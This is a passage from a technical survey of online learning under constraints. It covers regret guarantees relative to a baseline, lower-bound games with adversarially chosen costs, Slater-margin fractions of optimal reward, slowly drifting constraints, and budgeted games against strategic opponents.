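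DUET also starts with a low weight on a learning strategy and doubles that weight when the baseline has fallen far enough behind. It can't calculate R without T, so it starts with a small value for R. Whenever the learning strategy's estimated regret exceeds that value, DUET doubles the value and returns to the low starting weight. Each restart can add a fixed amount to the regret relative to the baseline. Because the value doubles every time, the number of restarts grows only logarithmically with T.

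The setting is more general than an ordinary bandit because an action may be a set of components, such as the road segments of a route. The learner observes the loss of each component it uses. The baseline must use every component with probability at least q, but it need not play every action. For example, a driver whose usual routes together cover every segment can learn about a route they have never taken. Hu and colleagues show that without this coverage, a logarithmic guarantee can force regret of order T/log T relative to the best action, roughly as one would expect from Lattimore's trade-off.

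The opponent may react to earlier rounds and to the learner's current mixed strategy, but not to the action drawn from it. Against such an opponent, DUET's regret relative to the best fixed action is of order √(T/q), up to logarithmic factors. If the losses come from a fixed distribution with a unique best action, the regret grows only as a power of log T. DUET achieves both bounds without requiring the case to be specified in advance.

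The factor 1/√q improves on the 1/q of Müller and colleagues for losses chosen by an opponent. Their two-instance argument gives a lower bound of order √(T/q) for long games if we allow logarithmic regret relative to the baseline. DUET therefore has the right dependence on T and q for ordinary bandits, up to logarithmic factors. Some factor beyond √T is unavoidable. Hu and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Even-Dar and colleagues showing that no algorithm can combine regret of order √T with a logarithmic baseline guarantee, even with two actions and full information.

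However, the logarithms are large. The bound for losses chosen by an opponent contains the cube of a term that is 26 for rock-paper-scissors over a million rounds. Even if the unspecified constant in front were 1, the bound would fall below T, the number of rounds, only after T reached about 30 billion.

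## When the opponent controls the constraint

In most of the problems so far, an action's average cost stayed the same throughout the game, so the learner could estimate it from past observations. An opponent who sets the costs can keep an action's cost within the limit for a thousand rounds and raise it above the limit in the next. Most work on this problem therefore replaces safety in every round with the weaker requirement that the total violation grow more slowly than T, but even this conflicts with low regret.

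From here on, we measure costs relative to the threshold, so a positive cost is an excess and a negative cost is slack. Costs lie between −1 and 1. We also use rewards instead of losses, because some guarantees are stated as a fraction of the best possible reward.

### A game that rules out low regret

The impossibility result comes from *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* by Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009). They use a game in which each player has two actions and the learner's average cost must not stay above zero.

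| Learner's action | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Bottom | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

The comparator is the best fixed mixed strategy whose average cost is at most zero, chosen with knowledge of how often the opponent played right. If the opponent played right in at most half of the rounds, the comparator always plays top and earns 1 per round. If the opponent always played right, the comparator can play top only half the time and earns 0.

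The opponent repeats two steps.

1. Play right until the learner's share of top, counted from the start of the game, is at most 3/4.
2. Play left for as many rounds as step 1 lasted.

If the learner's share of top never falls to 3/4, the opponent plays right forever and the learner's average cost stays above about 1/2. Otherwise, the opponent has played left and right equally often by the end of each cycle, so the comparator earns 1 per round. The learner's share of top was at most 3/4 when step 2 began, and step 2 takes up at most half of the game so far, so the share is at most 7/8 at the end of the cycle. The learner has then earned at most 7/8 per round, so its regret at the end of every cycle is at least one eighth of the number of rounds played.

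This proof requires the constraint to hold throughout the game. Suppose instead that the constraint applies only to the total cost at a known final round, and that the opponent plays right for the first half and then either left or right for the rest. The learner can play top for the first half, then stay with top if the opponent switches to left and change to bottom otherwise. Either way, it finishes with almost no regret or violation, even though its total cost was T/2 at the halfway point.

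### Two continuations of one history

A different example forces regret proportional to T even if the constraint applies only to the final total. It adapts a construction from *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024). In each of 10,000 rounds, a bold action earns 1 and a cautious action earns 0, so the opponent controls only the costs.

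| Action | Cost in rounds 1–5,000 | Later cost, with relief | Later cost, without relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Cautious | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Let N be the number of times the learner plays the bold action in the first half. Without relief, its total cost is at least

N − 0.1 × (10,000 − N) = 1.1N − 1,000,

even if it plays only the cautious action from then on. To avoid violation it must keep N to at most 909. The first half is identical in both continuations, so the same limit applies if relief comes. In that case, the comparator plays the bold action throughout, with a total cost of zero and a reward of 10,000. The learner earns at most 5,909, so its regret is at least 4,091.

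Each unit of allowed violation raises the limit on N by only 1/1.1, so allowing a violation that grows more slowly than T can't remove this regret. A learner that always plays the bold action in the first half has a violation of at least 4,500 if relief does not come.

In the earlier two-instance arguments, the learner could not collect enough data to tell the instances apart. Here the instances differ only in the second half, so the relative entropy of the first half is exactly zero. Even seeing every action's cost after each round would not help the learner tell them apart before then. This is why the regret is of order T instead of √T.

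The conflict arises only when costs depend on both players' choices. Mannor and colleagues show that it disappears if only the learner's action affects the cost, or if only the opponent's does and the constraint can always be met. *Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints* (Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies games of the first kind. A player's reward depends on the other players' actions, but its constraint depends only on its own action and on a context, such as the weather, that it sees before moving. The learner assumes that similar actions and contexts have similar costs, and it excludes an action when even the optimistic cost estimate is above the threshold. If there are finitely many contexts and the functions are smooth enough, regret and total violation both grow more slowly than T. These are upper bounds, and the learner may violate the constraint while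 it learns.

If the costs depend on both players, the learner has to aim lower. Mannor and colleagues set the target as the highest convex function of the opponent's mix of actions that never exceeds the comparator's average reward. In their game, the target is 1 − q when the opponent plays right in a share q of the rounds. At q = 1/2 the target is 1/2, while the comparator earns 1. The learner can reach the target by forecasting the opponent's mix and playing the best safe response to the forecast, provided that each forecast matches the opponent's average play over the rounds in which the learner makes it. With a single constraint, a matching lower bound shows that the learner can't reach any continuous target that is higher anywhere.

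Another option is to use the weaker comparator of Yu and colleagues, which must satisfy each round's actual constraint. In the example with two continuations, it could play the bold action with probability at most 1/11, so the learner would no longer have to match a strategy that relies on later relief.

### The fraction of the optimum that a margin guarantees

When an opponent chooses the costs, the Slater margin ρ is the largest slack that a single fixed strategy maintains in every round. A later round with more slack can't make up for an early round with little.

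Suppose first that the learner knows such a strategy. By the earlier calculation, its exploration allowance is ρ/(1 + ρ). If it follows an ordinary bandit algorithm with this probability and plays the known strategy otherwise, it is safe in every round, whatever the opponent does. But the allowance can never grow, because a future cost of 1 remains possible whatever the past costs were. The bandit algorithm's choices earn nearly as much as the best action, so the learner obtains at least a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward, minus an error of order √T. This fraction is 1/3 for ρ = 0.5, 1/11 for ρ = 0.1 and 1/101 for ρ = 0.01. With fixed cost distributions, by contrast, a small margin multiplied the regret by a larger factor but left it of order √T.

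*A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) obtains the same fraction for a learner that does not know a safe strategy. The learner needs only a lower bound ρ̂ on ρ. One algorithm chooses actions to maximise the reward minus a weight times the cost, while a second raises the weight when costs are too high. If the total violation approaches the amount that the remaining rounds could offset at ρ̂/2 per round, the learner ignores rewards and minimises costs until the end.

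Up to logarithmic factors, the total reward is at least

ρ/(1 + ρ) × (the comparator's reward) − order √T/ρ̂,

and the total violation is at most of order √T/ρ̂. Safe rounds may offset unsafe ones in this total. The theorem also requires ρ̂ to be at least 2/T^(1/4), so for ρ̂ = 0.1 it applies only from 160,000 rounds. If the costs turn out to be random, the same algorithm has ordinary regret of order √T/ρ̂, without having to know in advance which case it faces.

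Bernasconi and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction while its violation grows more slowly than T. (The printed theorem has its inequality reversed, but the text and proof make the intended direction clear.) The proof changes the example above in two ways. With relief, the bold action earns nothing in the second half, so the comparator's reward is 5,000. Without relief, the cautious action's slack shrinks to almost nothing, so the learner can't offset an early violation. It must keep 1.1N − 500 at or below about zero, which limits N to about 455. With relief, it earns only about 455 of the comparator's 5,000, or 1/11.

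The margin is 0.1 in the continuation with relief and almost zero in the one without. A learner that knew the margin was 0.1 in both cases could play the bold action 909 times and earn 2/11 of the comparator's reward. For a learner that knows ρ, this proof therefore rules out only fractions above 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which is up to twice what the algorithm of Castiglioni and colleagues guarantees. But if the comparator may ignore the constraint, the limit is ρ/(1 + ρ) even for a learner that knows everything. When the bold action has reward 1 and constraint cost 1 in every round, the learner can play it only 1/11 of the time without violating the constraint, while the comparator always plays it.

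Learners usually can't estimate ρ from early rounds, since the slack may disappear later. Bernasconi and colleagues remove the need for ρ̂ by requiring both component algorithms to have low regret over every stretch of the game. Low regret over the whole game is not enough, as an example with ρ = 0.1 shows. Two actions take turns earning 1 at zero cost during the first two thirds, and in the last third both earn nothing and cost 0.1. A learner that always picked the better of the two is ahead of the cautious action by 2T/3. At a price of 10, continuing with one of them in the last third is worse than the cautious action by 2 per round, which uses up exactly this lead. The learner ends with zero regret on the price-adjusted rewards but a violation of T/30. (The printed example gives a last cost of 1, but its calculation uses ρ.)

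Later algorithms reach the same fraction under other conditions. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) covers Markov decision processes, and its margin determines the fraction but does not appear in the violation bound. *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2024) defines the margin over single actions, which can make it smaller than a margin over mixed strategies. In *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026), the comparator may change its action from round to round.

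### Constraints that change slowly

In both continuations above, the opponent changes the costs at most once, so limiting the number of changes would not prevent the conflict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Gradient Equilibrium*, find the same obstacle in a forecasting problem, where the lower bound is on forecasting error rather than regret. The forecaster's average prediction must match the average of a series of zeros and ones, but no prediction may exceed 1/2. The series is either all zeros or half zeros followed by half ones. If the predictions in the first half sum to P, the final error is at least P/T in the first case and 1/4 − P/T in the second, so it is at least 1/8 in one of them. The forecaster can succeed if every short window of the series has an average of at most 1/2.

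Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, instead limit the size of each change and obtain zero violation. The learner picks a point xₜ from a convex set and then sees the entire loss function fₜ and cost function gₜ, without noise. Between consecutive rounds, the cost of any point changes by at most v, and the learner knows v. In the simplest version of their algorithm, the learner chooses the point that minimises the last loss fₜ₋₁ subject to

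gₜ₋₁(x) + v ≤ 0.

Safety follows in one line:

gₜ(xₜ) ≤ gₜ₋₁(xₜ) + v ≤ 0.

The first round needs a point that the learner already knows to be safe. There must also be a point with slack of at least G in every round, though not necessarily the same one. The comparator moves too, and is the best safe point in each round. For losses that are strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount), the regret is at most of order

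√((V_f + V_g)T),

where V_f bounds the total change in the losses and V_g = vT bounds the total change in the constraints. With fixed losses, T = 10,000 and v = 0.0001, this is 100, ignoring constants. If v stays the same as the game gets longer, the bound is linear in T.

A direct argument, not in the paper, shows how the margin G enters. The best safe point in round t costs at most v under the previous constraint. Moving it a fraction 2v/(G + v) of the way towards a point with slack G brings its cost down to −v, which meets the tightened constraint as long as v is at most G. If the set has diameter R and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, this move adds at most 2vLR/(G + v) to the loss. Over the whole run, the regret is therefore at most

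2V_f + 2LR·V_g/G + LR,

where the last term covers the first round. With L = R = 1 and G = 0.1, this is 21 in the example. The argument doesn't need strongly convex losses.

The factor 1/G is also unavoidable here. Suppose the learner chooses x between 0 and 1 and receives reward x, and the constraint is G(2x − 1) ± v/2 ≤ 0, where a fair coin decides the sign in each round. To be certain of staying safe, the learner must keep x at or below 1/2 − v/(4G). The comparator can depend on the sign and receives an average reward of 1/2, so the learner's expected regret is at least V_g/(4G). For fixed losses, this lower bound matches the direct upper bound up to a constant factor, apart from the first round.

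Solving a constrained problem in every round can be slow, so Hamoud and colleagues also give a version that adjusts a penalty on the cost and solves an easier problem. This version still has zero violation and sublinear regret. They also cite a result by Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024) for safe sets that only grow. A point that was safe once then remains safe, so the learner doesn't need to guard against harmful changes.

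### Budgets against a strategic opponent

A budget gives the learner a margin that the opponent can't remove. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* by Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), each round costs the learner between 0 and 1, depending on both players' actions, and the learner may spend at most bT in total (b is ρ_L in the paper's notation). A null action always costs nothing, so it has slack b against the per-round limit of b, whatever the opponent does. By the earlier mixing argument, a learner that follows a bandit algorithm with probability b and plays the null action otherwise gets about a fraction b of the best reward. Castiglioni and colleagues show that their fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) also becomes b after rescaling the costs.

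The learner of Fikioris and colleagues plays the null action, which spends nothing, in round t whenever its past spending exceeds bt − 1. Otherwise, it spends at most 1 in that round, which brings its total to at most bt. Its total spending therefore never exceeds bt after any round t. This bound holds for actual spending, not just expected spending.

Since low regret against every opponent is impossible, they replace it with two other guarantees. The first limits what the opponent can gain by exploiting the learner's predictability, whereas the guarantees relative to minimax baselines limited the learner's losses. Suppose the opponent commits in advance to one or two phases, with a fixed mixed strategy in each, and the learner responds as well as its per-round budget allows. The opponent's budgeted Stackelberg value is the best average reward it can get this way. Against the new learner,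 no opponent can earn more than this value times T plus an error of order √T, even if it adapts to everything the learner does.

The second guarantee bounds the learner's regret on its own reward when the opponent uses a fixed mixed strategy within each of S intervals. For a fixed number of actions, the regret on every interval is of order √(ST)/b. The learner doesn't need to know where the intervals begin, but after every round it must see the reward and cost of every action available to it, which is more than bandit feedback provides.

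Low regret on every interval would not be enough for the first guarantee. Fikioris and colleagues give a game without budgets in which a standard gradient method has regret of order √T on every interval, yet an opponent can earn about T/2 against it, more than the opponent's Stackelberg total of T/3. Their learner forecasts the rewards and costs of its actions and plays the best response its budget allows, usually a mixture of two actions. To prevent manipulation, the forecast errors must average out over the rounds in which the learner plays the same response. To keep regret low, the errors in forecast costs must also average out when weighted by the price of the budget.

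This price is the extra reward that one more unit of spending could bring. It is at most 1/b, because rewards don't exceed 1 and the null action is free. An error of ε in a forecast cost can therefore change the reward by up to ε/b, much as an uncertainty of ε became a loss of ε/ρ for fixed cost distributions. If the learner has n actions and an opponent without a budget has k, the full error in the first guarantee is of order

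(n√k + √n/b)(√T + k).

With four actions per player and a million rounds, this is about 28,000 for b = 0.1 and 209,000 for b = 0.01, ignoring constants. If the opponent also has a budget, the error is multiplied by one over the opponent's per-round budget.

The limit on the opponent's payoff is essentially tight, because an opponent that commits to at most two phases can get nearly its Stackelberg value against this learner. The errors of order √T, including their dependence on b, are only upper bounds.
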